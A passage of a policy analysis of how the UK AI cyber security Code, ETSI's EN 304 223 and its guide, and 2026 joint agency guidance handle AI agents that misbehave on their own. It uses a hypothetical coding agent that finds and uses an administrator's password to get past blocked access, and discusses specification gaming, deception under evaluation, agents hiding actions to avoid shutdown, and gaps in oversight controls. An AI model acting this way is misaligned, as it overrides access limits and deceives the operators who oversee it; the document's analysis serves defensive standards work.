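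The AI system itself is the only possible source of a compromise that no provision of the Code names or clearly describes. Outside attackers appear throughout. Under provisions 9.4 and 9.4.1, developers should check that a model's outputs don't help operators or users reverse engineer it or gain "unintended influence" over the system. Principle 7 covers suppliers, and the Code also covers malfunctions such as drift.

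A model's own behaviour could enter a threat model through provision 3.2 of the Code. If developers identify "AI security threats" that they can't resolve, they must tell system operators, who must tell end-users. A developer whose tests show that a model searches for passwords when access controls block it would have to pass this on if the developer considers it a security threat. If the developer's safety team ran the test and filed the result as a safety problem, the operator might never hear about it.

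### Provisions that limit the system whatever the cause

Most of the provisions that could affect a misbehaving system are general controls. The last column of the table shows how far each provision accounts for the system itself as a source of threats.

| Provision | Status | What organisations do under it | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Shall | Design systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure | Failure or unexpected behaviour |
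| 2.6 | Shall | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risks | General control |
| 3.1.2 | Shall | Manage security risks from model functions that the system doesn't need | General control |
| 4.1 | Should | Build in and maintain the means for human oversight | General control |
| 4.3 | Shall, if human oversight is a risk control | Build, verify and maintain technical measures so that oversight reduces the risk | General control |
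| 12.1 | Shall | Log the actions of the system and its users | General control |
| 12.2 | Should | Analyse logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour | Failure or unexpected behaviour |
| 12.3 | Should | Monitor the system's internal states where this helps against security threats | General control |
| 12.4 | Should | Monitor performance for changes in behaviour that could affect security | General control |

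Provision 2.6 is the most relevant to agents. The least-privilege advice in the 2023 guidelines was mainly about users, whereas 2.6 refers directly to "the permissions granted to the AI system on other systems". But it covers only permissions that someone granted. If an agent finds a password that nobody meant it to have, it gains access that the assessment didn't cover. The draft also mentioned "external AI and non-AI fail-safes if necessary", which might have stopped the agent, but DSIT removed the phrase.

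Provision 3.1.2 deals with functions that a model has but the system doesn't use. DSIT's example is a model that accepts several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one. An unused image input gives an attacker another way in. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that can browse the web but never needs to. It helps less with a coding agent, because the abilities that would let it get around a block, such as searching files and running commands, are the ones the company wanted.

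Principle 4, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", covers human oversight. DSIT doesn't explain what the overseers should guard against, though a warning about systems that act on their own would seem to fit here. Provision 4.1 only recommends that organisations make oversight possible. Provision 4.3 is a requirement, but it applies only "where human oversight is a risk control", so an organisation that never chose to rely on oversight can ignore it.

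The draft required developers and system operators to provide "effective safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes", with trained human oversight as one option. In the final text, DSIT replaced this requirement with a recommendation for oversight. DSIT said it made the change because some respondents had misunderstood principle 4 and others found it too burdensome.

The testing requirements changed similarly. The draft required developers to "validate that AI models perform as intended", and DSIT recommended red teaming. The final Code requires them to test models and systems "as part of a security assessment process". The draft wording would have given developers a reason to test how an agent behaves when something blocks its task, even with no attacker involved, whereas a security assessment may consist entirely of simulated attacks. DSIT said it scaled back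 the provisions because respondents found them too detailed and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

DSIT was trying to make the Code shorter and less prescriptive, and it moved some of the detail to the implementation guide. The effect on how the Code treats misbehaving systems was probably accidental, and there is no sign that DSIT removed any of this material to avoid the subject.

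Provision 12.1 of the final Code improved on the draft's logging provision. It states that operators "shall" log "system and user actions", whereas the draft stated that they "should" log inputs and outputs. DSIT called this a slight amendment, although it turned a recommendation into a requirement. The change also matters for agents, because investigators will need a record of the commands an agent ran, not only its prompts.

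DSIT also strengthened 12.3. The draft suggested that organisations "consider logging" a model's internal states, the values it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. In the final version, they should monitor these states where this could help them "address security threats". A team with the right skills might use such monitoring to look for a hidden backdoor, or for signs that an agent's visible explanations don't match what it is doing. DSIT gives no examples, and most organisations that deploy somebody else's model can't see its internal states.

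Provision 12.4 repeats the 2023 guidelines' advice on changes in behaviour almost word for word. It has the same weakness with an agent that has misbehaved since its first day, because that agent's behaviour may not change. The Code improves on DSIT's draft, which suggested that operators detect changes by looking for "anomalous inputs" and so would have pointed them towards an outside cause. Without that suggestion, 12.4 is neutral about causes and arguably belongs in the middle degree with 12.2. It is better counted as a general control, because it describes what to measure rather than what might go wrong.

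### Developers, operators and affected entities

DSIT defines five groups of stakeholders:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System operators deploy one in their own infrastructure, or do so for others under contract.
- Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data that a system uses.
- End-users are employees and UK consumers who use a system.
- Affected entities are people and technologies outside these groups that AI may affect in some way.

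One organisation can have several roles. A bank that trains its own fraud detector and runs it on its own servers is both a developer and a system operator. The Code mostly does not cover companies that sell models or components without developing or deploying them.

Only people and organisations have duties under the Code, which is appropriate because a coding agent cannot be held accountable. But DSIT has no corresponding list of who or what might cause harm, so the stakeholder list is the document's only list of actors. In it, AI systems are things that people create, deploy and use. The only reference to "autonomous systems" is in the definition of affected entities, where they are examples of affected technologies.

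Another problem with that definition is that DSIT describes affected entities as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. This is odd because DSIT created the group after respondents asked it to include technology and consumers affected by AI. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of the people and groups involved with AI, has almost the same definition but covers those "directly or indirectly affected". The two definitions share a sentence nearly word for word, so DSIT may have miscopied the American text. But "not directly affected" also appears in DSIT's response, which makes a simple typing error less likely.

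The difference matters to an outside victim. Suppose a company's agent breaks into a hospital's server while looking for data it needs for a task. The hospital didn't build, deploy or use the agent, so it isn't a developer, operator or end-user, and it doesn't control the agent's data. The only category left is affected entity, but that covers only indirect effects and the break-in affected the hospital directly, so the Code, read literally, has no category for it.

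A generous reading would count the hospital as an affected entity, but it would gain little. Under provision 10.3, developers and operators "should support End-users and Affected Entities during and following a cyber security incident". DSIT adds that they should document the process and agree it in contracts with end-users. The hospital has no contract with the company and may not know that the company exists, and no provision requires the company to inform it. Penketh reports that the BCS panel had asked for "Society at Large" as a stakeholder, because security failures affect everyone. That would have included the hospital among the stakeholders, but DSIT would still have had to decide what duties others had towards it.

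### Autonomy and threat modelling in the glossary

In the glossary, DSIT writes that AI systems "can operate with varying levels of autonomy" and adapt to their environment or data. The draft glossary defined AI even more plainly, as products and services that are "adaptable" and "autonomous". DSIT therefore recognised the property that lets a system start a compromise, but didn't include it in its definitions of threats.

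The glossary defines an adversarial attack as "an attempt to manipulate an AI model" and threat modelling as dealing with "potential security threats to a system". In both definitions, the system is the target. The entry for "guardrails" comes closest to treating the system as something that needs restraint, because DSIT defines them as constraints that limit a system's "outputs and behaviours". But the provisions mention guardrails only once, in 8.1.1, where developers should document them.

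The Code is also inconsistent about when threat modelling should happen. The glossary confines it to a system's "design and development phases", but provision 3.1.1 requires it whenever someone introduces or updates a setting or configuration option "at any stage of the AI lifecycle", and 3.1 recommends regular reviews. The provisions should take precedence, because the "shall" is in 3.1.1 and the glossary only explains terms. An operator who looked up "threat modelling" in the glossary might still conclude that it was the developer's job and was finished before the system arrived.

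Provision 3.1.1 is useful for agents because it covers "any security risks" from a new setting, not only attacks. A company that connects its coding agent to the customer database has changed the configuration and must consider the risks again. If an engineer gives the same agent a much harder task, no setting has changed, so the provision does not require a new review, although the agent may now have more reason to look for a way around its restrictions.

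## The ETSI baseline standard and its implementation guide

ETSI kept nearly all of the Code's text in the international standard that DSIT had planned. It published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and a later version became a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. The implementation guide that ETSI published in May comes closer than either version to describing an AI system as the source of a compromise.

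### What a European Standard is and whom it binds

The committee that drafts a technical specification can approve it alone. ETSI's committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence drafted TS 104 223. According to ETSI's announcement, its members include representatives of international organisations and government bodies, and cyber security experts. A European Standard needs wider approval, so national standards bodies comment and vote on it. For EN 304 223, this procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day.

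National standards bodies must then publish a European Standard as a national standard or endorse it, and withdraw any conflicting national standards. For EN 304 223, they had until 30 September 2026. The Estonian body's edition has been valid since 31 December 2025 (EVS, 2025), and the Slovenian body also has an edition (SIST, 2026).

These duties fall on the standards bodies, and no company has to follow EN 304 223 just because it is a European Standard. If the European Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law, a product that met the standard would count as meeting the matching parts of that law. But EVS lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223. ETSI mentions the EU's AI Act in the standard only to explain that a "developer" may be a "provider" under the act and a "system operator" may be a "deployer", and doesn't claim that following the standard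 satisfies the act.

The standard is more likely to bind a company through a contract. Under provision 2.7, developers and operators who work with an outside provider have to investigate it and should make sure that it adheres to the standard. ETSI's implementation guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), advises a company building a chatbot to ask its cloud and model suppliers for evidence of compliance. A supplier asked by enough customers may decide that complying is easier than explaining why it doesn't. But the customers would be asking about the standard, so anything that appears only in the guide would not be in the contract unless somebody added it.

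### The conformance document and other companions

ETSI's conformance document, TS 104 216, is meant to give customers a way to judge evidence of compliance. ETSI describes it in the introduction to EN 304 223 as though it already existed, but wired-gov, a news service for the British public sector, reported in January 2026 that it was still in development.

Without a finished conformance document, organisations and their customers have to decide for themselves what counts as meeting a provision. Provision 2.6, for example, requires a risk assessment of the permissions an AI system has on other systems. The operator of a coding agent might do this with one line in a spreadsheet, or with a week of tests in which the agent repeatedly encounters blocked tasks. A conformance document could require evidence from such tests without any change to the standard.

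DSIT's promised update to the UK Code, which wired-gov expected "soon", had not appeared on the Code's page by May 2026. The update may not improve the Code's treatment of misbehaving systems. If DSIT adopts ETSI's glossary, the Code will no longer include the statement that AI systems can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

ETSI has also planned a report, TR 104 159, on applying the standard to generative AI. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a page on a software quality website, lists the report as forthcoming. Most current agents run on generative models, so the report would be a natural place to discuss what agents do when something blocks them.

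### What ETSI kept and what it changed

The provisions of EN 304 223 repeat the Code's almost word for word, so they account for a compromise by the system itself no better or worse than the Code's do. The ETSI text also keeps some of the Code's oddities. It defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. Its definition of end-users refers to "the voluntary Code", which makes little sense in a European Standard.

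The committee evidently edited the text lightly, so the text's failure to name the AI system as a threat is weak evidence that the committee considered the idea and rejected it. More probably, the committee inherited the omission from DSIT.

The biggest formal change between April and December was to the status of the references. In TS 104 223, ETSI listed 21 publications, including white papers and frameworks from Amazon, Cisco and Google, as "normative", meaning "necessary for the application" of the specification. Taken literally, even a small business securing a chatbot would have needed all 21. In EN 304 223, ETSI reclassified the whole list as "informative", so none of the publications is required for conformance.

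ETSI didn't update the reference list in EN 304 223. Apart from ETSI's own documents, no dated entry is later than 2024. The list includes the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although NIST published a new edition in 2025. The standard was new in December 2025, but its account of the threats dates from a period when few companies had agents doing long tasks by themselves.

### "Human-defined objectives"

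ETSI rewrote DSIT's definition of an AI system. DSIT's glossary mentioned autonomy and said that AI systems can adapt to their environment or data. Both versions of the ETSI standard instead define an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The standard mentions autonomous systems only in its definition of affected entities.

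The change was probably meant to align the definitions with other standards and had nothing to do with threats. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025), a set of slides by the chair of ETSI's committee, describes another of the committee's documents as a common terminology for AI "aligned to CEN/ISO", meaning European and international standards. ETSI also lists ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms, among its references. Using shared definitions, rather than those of one government department, would help the committee's documents work together.

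Still, ETSI's new definition assumes that people set the objectives an AI system pursues, and it leaves open how the system pursues them. The assumption is true for many agents, but they can still be a source of compromise. For example, a coding agent working towards an objective set by a person may choose an unauthorised means, such as using an administrator's password to get past a block.

The 2016 racing agent that crashed its boat repeatedly to collect points also fits, in a way. People defined the score it maximised, but they had meant the agent to win races. The definition leaves unclear whether "human-defined" refers to the objective somebody wrote down or the one they had in mind.

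The assumption fails when training instils an objective that nobody wrote down or wanted. No sensible assessor would accept that such a system falls outside the standard, even though a literal reading of the definition of an AI system would exclude it. The more realistic danger is that a developer treats the system's objective as known and fixed, and looks for threats only in the inputs, the training data and the supply chain. A threat-modelling team would then be unlikely to list "the system pursues the objectives we gave it" as an assumption, because it is already part of the definition.

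ETSI's definition of training has a similar gap. It describes showing a model "labelled data" and adjusting its parameters to reduce errors, which fits a fraud detector trained on transactions marked as honest or fraudulent, but not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels, and it is a likely way for an agent to acquire habits its developers never intended. NCSC's machine-learning principles also leave it out, so a developer who consults both documents will find very little about it.

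The standard also barely mentions actions. They appear in a note to the definition of "prediction", where ETSI explains that predictions can be followed by "recommendations, decisions and actions". That is a reasonable description of a fraud detector, whose prediction may lead to a blocked payment, but it fits an agent less well, because an agent takes dozens of actions in a row and each result influences the next step.

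The standard drops the mention of autonomy in the Code's glossary. This matters only a little, because no provision of the Code relied on it, but readers of the standard can no longer cite that mention when arguing that a threat model should consider autonomy.

ETSI didn't design the standard for academics who create and test AI systems only for research and never deploy them. This limit on scope is reasonable if the main worry is an attack on a system that people depend on, but less reasonable for an agent with internet access, which could break into somebody else's server during a test.

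### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in the references

One item on ETSI's reference list, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, deals directly with autonomy. It was the company's plan for tracking dangerous capabilities in its own models, and its model autonomy category included a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control or acquire resources. This is close to treating the AI system itself as the source of the threat, although OpenAI was also concerned about people exploiting such a model.

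The category had no visible effect on the provisions. ETSI cites the framework only under principle 2, on designing a system for security. That principle requires developers and operators to assess whether they need an AI system, keep an audit trail, investigate outside components and limit permissions. It doesn't require anyone to find out what a model can do without human direction. The limit on permissions is the closest match, but it would be just as useful in a standard that didn't consider model autonomy.

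ETSI also puts the reference in an odd place. OpenAI's framework is largely about evaluating models, yet ETSI doesn't cite it under principle 9, which covers testing and evaluation. ETSI doesn't cite the framework under principle 4 either, on human responsibility, where a warning about autonomous models would have been useful. The references there are to OWASP's AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS and a publication by Germany's information security agency.

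Between April and December 2025, the framework was formally "necessary" for applying TS 104 223, so one could have argued that the specification covered model autonomy. The argument was weak because ETSI gave no instructions on what to do with the framework, and the reclassification removed its basis.

### Excessive agency as a listed threat

The UK's DSIT commissioned the implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a senior security architect at the software company Kainos, and officials from DSIT and NCSC reviewed each draft. The UK government planned from the start to submit the guide to ETSI, which published its own version as TR 104 128 a month after the technical specification.

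For each provision, the guide lists related threats or risks, example controls, and advice for four scenarios: a chatbot built on someone else's model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to a large language model, and a small organisation that releases one openly. The threat entries are especially useful because the Code and the standard rarely explain what a provision is meant to prevent.

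Both versions of the guide list "excessive agency" as a common threat, alongside prompt injection. ETSI and Sotiropoulos define it as a situation in which an AI system can make decisions or take actions "beyond its intended scope", which may lead to "unintended consequences or misuse". Unintended consequences, unlike misuse, don't need a person, so excessive agency is the first threat listed in this family of documents that comes from what the system can do and doesn't require an attacker.

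The definition of excessive agency covers only part of the threats that come from the system itself. Excessive agency is a condition, so a chatbot that can issue refunds of any size has it even if it never issues a wrong one. The definition covers what a system is able to do, but not the possibility that the system might look for more access because its task requires it. A coding agent with few permissions might seem safe on this test until it finds a password. The wording does allow the reading that an agent able to find and use the password could already act beyond its scope, but a developer would have to think of the password beforehand to apply the definition that way.

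On the scale used so far, the guide names part of the threat, so a team following it has a specific item to put in its threat model. That is more than the team would get from the standard or from the phrase "behaves unexpectedly" in the 2023 guidelines.

The guide also helps to interpret DSIT's exclusion of "the cyber security risks that stem from AI". Sotiropoulos puts misuse out of scope, such as people using AI to produce misinformation or conduct cyber attacks, but keeps excessive agency in scope. DSIT reviewed the text, so it apparently saw no conflict between its exclusion and a threat that arises from a system's own abilities. This supports the view that DSIT wanted to exclude criminals who use AI, and gave little thought to agents that break into systems on their own.

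Among its own changes to the guide, ETSI removed from the glossary the British definition of AI, which referred to autonomy, but kept a definition of agentic systems as ones that execute actions autonomously "to achieve their goals". The guide therefore attributes goals to the system, while the standard describes objectives as human-defined. The drafters probably didn't notice the difference.

ETSI also added terms from product safety. A "hazard" is "a potential source of harm", and under provision 2.4, on outside components, ETSI explains that risks to AI security include those that can lead to hazardous situations for people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It refers readers to separate European work on risk management for more. Sotiropoulos had no such passage in his entry on 2.4. Safety engineers use "hazard" for anything that could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it,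 so the word covers a misbehaving agent. ETSI did not use the idea in its entry on threat modelling, where it would have given developers a reason to include the agent.

### What the guide's entries assume about attackers

The following table shows what ETSI gives as the threat behind some of the provisions that matter most for agents.

| Provision | Threat or risk in the guide | Does it need an attacker? |
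|---|---|---|
| 2.1, deciding whether to build an AI system | Unexpected behaviour and vulnerabilities in a system poorly suited to its setting | No |
| 2.2, withstanding attacks and failure | Breaches that get past the first defences | Usually |
| 2.6, permissions | Actions that are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce | Not always |
| 3.1, threat modelling | Data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference | Yes |
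| 3.1.2, superfluous functions | A larger attack surface, and exploitation or misuse of unused features | Yes, or a user who misuses the system |
| 3.4, continuous monitoring | Remaining risk that malicious actors exploit | Yes |
| 4.1, human oversight | Incorrect outputs or decisions that people can't easily check or override | No |
| 7.2, poorly documented components | Data leaks or unexpected behaviour | Not always |

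Most of the problems in the guide that don't involve an attacker are mistakes or bad choices of technology. The exception is the entry on permissions, where ETSI discusses systems that can "decide and conduct" their own actions and warns that these actions "are not fully predictable, and can be coerced by an attacker". This could lead to unauthorised access, data exfiltration (copying data out of an organisation) and privilege escalation (gaining more access than the owner granted).

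The sentence gives two causes, unpredictability and coercion, and only coercion involves an attacker. If unpredictability alone can lead to privilege escalation, the entry covers a coding agent that takes an administrator's password without permission. But ETSI then refers to "this risk" in the singular and directs readers to the privilege escalation page in MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attackers' techniques. ETSI may therefore have been thinking mostly of coercion.

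"Not fully predictable" also describes the problem imperfectly, because it suggests a system that occasionally does something random. An agent that searches for a password every time access controls block it is quite predictable once somebody has tested it, and its owner needs to know that it adapts to obstacles. A developer worried about random actions might test an agent many times on ordinary tasks without ever blocking it from completing one.

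ETSI's recommended controls are better than its explanation. It wants the risk assessment to cover "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones". Nobody can list every state of a large language model, so a developer can't follow this literally. In practice, a developer can assume that the system will take any action its permissions allow, and ask whether the organisation could accept the result. Vassilev and colleagues similarly suggest that designers assume a model will do whatever undesirable things it can, but ETSI doesn't make the assumption depend on malicious input.

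For the chatbot, ETSI suggests listing every proposed integration and its permissions, then asking a security specialist what harm they could do with that access. Developers should also consider what would happen if the system used the integrations in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. The exercise is useful because the answer doesn't depend on who or what controls the integrations. A specialist given the coding agent's access to a customer database would quickly see that they could copy the database.

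Like provision 2.6, the exercise covers only the access that somebody meant to grant. To find a forgotten password, the specialist would have to search the agent's machine as the agent might. ETSI doesn't suggest this in its advice for the chatbot, though a careful specialist might think of it.

### Threat modelling, unused functions and recovery

The entry on threat modelling should matter most, but it is disappointing. ETSI explains that AI systems face attacks that traditional threat models can't account for, and refers developers to OWASP and MITRE for lists of them. OWASP's list of top risks for language-model applications includes excessive agency, and ETSI cites that list for its definition of the term. But the threat modelling entry mentions neither excessive agency nor agentic systems. If one employee wrote a company's threat model from this entry and another reviewed permissions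 from the entry on 2.6, only the second would read that an AI system can decide on its own actions.

For companies that sell access to a language model, ETSI adds "overreliance" to the threat model, which means that people trust the model too much. Overreliance can cause damage without an attacker, when someone relies on a bad answer.

The entry on 2.1 also points these companies to loss of control, though indirectly and in a way that is easy to miss. ETSI tells them to include emerging risks from "recent reports on the risks of general-purpose systems" in their risk assessment, and cites the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which discusses loss of control among other risks. This is stronger than the 2023 guidelines' listing of a paper on rogue AI as further reading, because ETSI cites the report in an instruction about risk assessment. For the chatbot,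 the scenario closest to a company deploying an agent, the same entry concentrates on internal data, abuse and misleading content.

In some places the guide is narrower than the standard. Provision 2.2 requires systems to withstand "AI system failure" and leaves the cause open. In the guide, ETSI explains this as defence in depth for when organisations fail to prevent breaches, and most of its specific examples involve attacks such as prompt injection and poisoning. Provision 3.4 states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls are applied. The guide describes the danger as malicious actors exploiting this remaining risk, and all four of its scenarios involve new attacks or safeguards against them. Readers who consult the guide on these two provisions will get a stronger impression that every threat comes from a person.

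The advice on superfluous functions is also mostly about attackers, but one remark could apply to the system's own behaviour. ETSI tells the developer of a fraud detector to enable advanced features, "such as the use of RL algorithm to explore a complex space", only after fully understanding the security implications. Exploration is how a reinforcement learning (RL) system finds routes to a reward that its designers didn't foresee. ETSI doesn't explain what the security implications might be, and it puts the warning in the scenario where it is least likely to matter. A company selling a language model for use in agents would need it much more.

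Recovery plans also tend to rely on the system having worked properly before the incident. ETSI advises organisations to keep backups so that they can return to a "known good state" after an incident such as data poisoning. If a model learned to get around access controls during its original training, every backup of it will have the same behaviour. The advice for chatbots is more useful here because it includes the option of switching to another supplier's model or to scripted replies, which can't search for passwords.

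### Human oversight

The guide explains why human oversight is needed, which principle 4 does not. ETSI warns that without oversight, AI systems will produce incorrect outputs or decisions that people find hard to interpret, verify or override, which could lead to unintended consequences, misuse or harm. These failures don't require an attacker, but the stated problem is still error, so the warning reaches the middle degree of anticipation.

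ETSI distinguishes two ways of controlling a chatbot that acts by itself. If it schedules appointments or orders office supplies, the harm from a mistake is low to moderate, so it is enough that a person can cancel the action afterwards. If it offers customers personalised packages, the legal and reputational risks are higher, so an employee has to approve each offer first. This distinction is sensible and carries over to agents, because some actions, such as sending customer data outside the company, cannot be undone.

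Both methods apply to actions that the designers planned. They decided that the chatbot would order supplies and attached a control to that feature. A coding agent that finds a password and logs in to another system isn't using a feature they planned, so no approval screen appears. To catch it, the company would need a control on the other system or on all of the agent's network connections.

The guide covers the weaknesses of human reviewers well. ETSI warns against designs that train people to click an approve button without thinking, and suggests measuring how often reviewers judge correctly. In its hiring chatbot example, the company regularly checks a sample of candidates the system rejected to see whether staff were right to confirm or overrule the rejections. A company could also check how reviewers handle an agent's permission requests, mixing in some that they should refuse.

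For provision 4.3, ETSI suggests giving reviewers a summary of a chatbot's reasoning, including the key inputs from the user. This helps when the system has made an ordinary mistake, such as overlooking a symptom a patient mentioned. It helps less if the summary leaves out an unauthorised step, because a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell that anything is missing. The provision on logging would give the reviewer an independent record, but ETSI doesn't link the two provisions in this entry.

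### What follows when the guide goes further than the standard

ETSI's guide is a technical report, and its list of permitted verbs leaves out "shall", so it sets no requirements. ETSI also explains that organisations can meet the provisions in ways other than those in its examples. An organisation can therefore conform to EN 304 223 without considering excessive agency. If an assessor objected that the organisation's threat model contained only human attackers, the organisation could reply that provision 3.1 mentions only attacks and that the guide is optional.

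Putting details in a guide makes sense because threats from agents are changing quickly, and ETSI can revise a technical report without the national vote that a European Standard needs. More small businesses may also read the guide than the standard, since ETSI announced it as practical help for them, with case studies. A small business that follows the guide's entry on permissions will be better prepared for a misbehaving agent than a large one that only checks off the standard's provisions.

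A team that has never considered that its agent might misbehave has no reason to look up the guide's optional advice on permissions, because provision 2.6 looks like ordinary least privilege, which security teams believe they already understand. The advice is useful, but the teams that will find it are those that already suspect the problem.

The guide could still become more influential. ETSI says that organisations can use it to define test scenarios and draw up a test plan for the specification. If the conformance document also bases its tests on the guide, an assessor might one day ask for evidence that a risk assessment covered unexpected model states and excessive agency. An operator whose assessment listed only human attackers would then find it hard to pass.

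## The 2026 joint guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, less than five months after ETSI adopted its standard, six cyber security agencies published guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the UK's NCSC, and the cyber security agencies of Canada and New Zealand. It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents built on large language models, and it contains only recommendations.

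The agencies cover threats to agents, vulnerabilities within them, and "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". DSIT's 2024 wording excluded the last of these, along with all other cyber security risks that stem from AI. The new scope was deliberate, since New Zealand's agency repeated it in its own announcement, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026).

The agencies also describe AI systems differently from ETSI, whose standard assumes "human-defined objectives". They say an agent can pursue "underspecified objectives", make long-term plans and work without continuous human intervention. One of their example goals is "minimise downtime for this server". A person defines that objective but leaves the agent to work out which ways of reaching it are acceptable.

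### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Group | What it covers | Scenario | What starts the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with more access than they need, and stolen or faked agent identities | An intruder uses a procurement agent's access to change contracts and approve payments | An outside attacker |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, permission checks made only at start-up, weak separation between agents | An intruder gets in through a scheduling component and reaches billing and refunds | An outside attacker |
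| Behaviour | Agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable | An update agent deletes firewall logs because a prompt asks it to | A malicious insider |
| Structure | Errors and attacks that spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep replanning until they strain the system, then pick a harmful tool | A design flaw, possibly followed by an attack |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions and logs that don't reveal who did what | Several agents produce a wrong result together and nobody can trace the cause | An error |

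No agent in the five scenarios breaks security to advance its own task. Even the behaviour scenario depends on an insider, who asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete the logs and follows the instruction.

In the privilege group, the agencies define "privilege compromise" as an agent gaining more access rights than its function requires. The coding agent that finds an administrator's password would meet that definition. But the causes they list are misconfiguration, overly broad permissions and roles inherited by accident, which are all mistakes by the organisation. The agencies don't mention an agent that searches for more access.

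The structure group has an entry called "Rogue agents", by which the agencies mean agents that somebody has compromised, for example by stealing credentials or tampering with the supply chain. Hendrycks and colleagues used "rogue" differently.

The risks in the accountability group affect how investigators would identify the source of a compromise. Agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents that operators can't see, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different days. The agencies also describe the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone without privileges tricks into using the agent's privileges. The resulting logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

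### Behaviour risks in detail

The behaviour group has four entries. Under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may find shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve a goal but defeat its intention or create security vulnerabilities. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. They call this specification gaming, the term CAISI used in its January request for information.

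The same entry covers misinterpretation of ambiguous instructions and over-optimisation, where an agent takes extreme or unsafe actions because nobody has clearly enforced its boundaries. A misread instruction is a malfunction, whereas specification gaming can make the system itself the source of a compromise if the action is unauthorised. The uptime example leaves this open, because the agencies don't say whether the agent had authority over updates. The example is also rather mild, because the agent weakens the system but an attacker still has to exploit the missing patches. An agent that used somebody else's password to keep a server running would have illustrated the risk better.

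In the entry on deceptive behaviour, the agencies attribute part of the problem to how designers optimise agents for important tests, which can teach an agent to adapt its behaviour to the situation. An agent may then behave differently under evaluation, as if it had "a kind of 'awareness'". The agencies define strategic deception as giving false information or hiding true capabilities and intentions, and report that some AI systems have shown a capacity for it. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained, or conceal a vulnerability it has discovered.

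The agencies describe no test or incident to support this. The examples still differ in kind from drift or a misread instruction. A fraud detector that has lost accuracy doesn't hide its mistakes, but a deceptive agent might, so an operator who suspects deception can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

"Emergent capabilities and unpredictable behaviour" covers abilities that designers did not program or foresee. Agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences, and interactions between several agents may become unstable. The agencies mostly describe these behaviours as a way for minor errors to grow into major ones, and acknowledge that they make it difficult to assess security fully before deployment.

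The last entry, on malicious exploitation, covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoned data again. The agencies warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent "as an insider threat", because it has legitimate access and appears to function normally. They don't apply this comparison to an agent that conceals its own actions, though it would fit at least as well.

### Where the guidance falls on the scale

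The agencies use "risk" for all five groups, including attacks, so it means little that they don't call a misbehaving agent a "threat". It matters more whether a developer who follows the guidance has to consider the agent as a possible source of harm and choose defences against it.

The guidance anticipates goal misalignment and deception to the most explicit degree. The agencies describe behaviour that serves the agent's objective, needs no attacker and works against the people in charge, and they recommend tests for it. In a passage on how the technology is changing, they also write that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives", which nearly defines the system as the source of the threat. The guidance anticipates misinterpretation and emergent behaviour only to the middle degree, because the agencies present them as errors and unpredictability.

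The guidance's threat-modelling advice is weaker than its list of risks. It tells operators to base their threat models on taxonomies such as those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, prepare for "agent compromise", and update their risk models to reflect "emerging malicious trends". The agencies later concede that two of these sources, OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, concentrate on language models and may miss what is unique to agents, but their concern is missing "attack vectors". An operator who read only the paragraph on threat modelling could still produce a model that includes only human adversaries.

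The guidance also recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering technique for finding dangers that arise from interactions between components, including people, when no single part is at fault. The agencies want organisations to use it for safety and security together. This would help a company whose safety and security teams each assume that the other is responsible for a misbehaving agent. The recommendation appears near the end of the guidance, as advice to practitioners and researchers on future risks.

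Summaries of the guidance vary widely in how much attention they give the behaviour group. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists goal misalignment and emergent or deceptive behaviour among the main dangers. CISA's announcement (2026) mentions emergent behaviours but not deception. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) includes prompt injection and excessive permissions in its list of key risks but omits the behaviour group, and mentions unexpected behaviour only in connection with testing and planning. A client who read only that list would not learn that an agent might mislead its operator.

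### Assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". They advise organisations to plan deployments accordingly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains.

The wording recalls "behaves unexpectedly" in the 2023 guidelines, which could have meant only that a model gives wrong answers. That narrow interpretation is hard to defend for the 2026 guidance, which also describes agents that evade constraints and misreport what they have done. The 2026 advice is also firmer, since it tells operators to assume that a component may behave unexpectedly, whereas the 2023 guidelines advised providers to understand the impact if one did.

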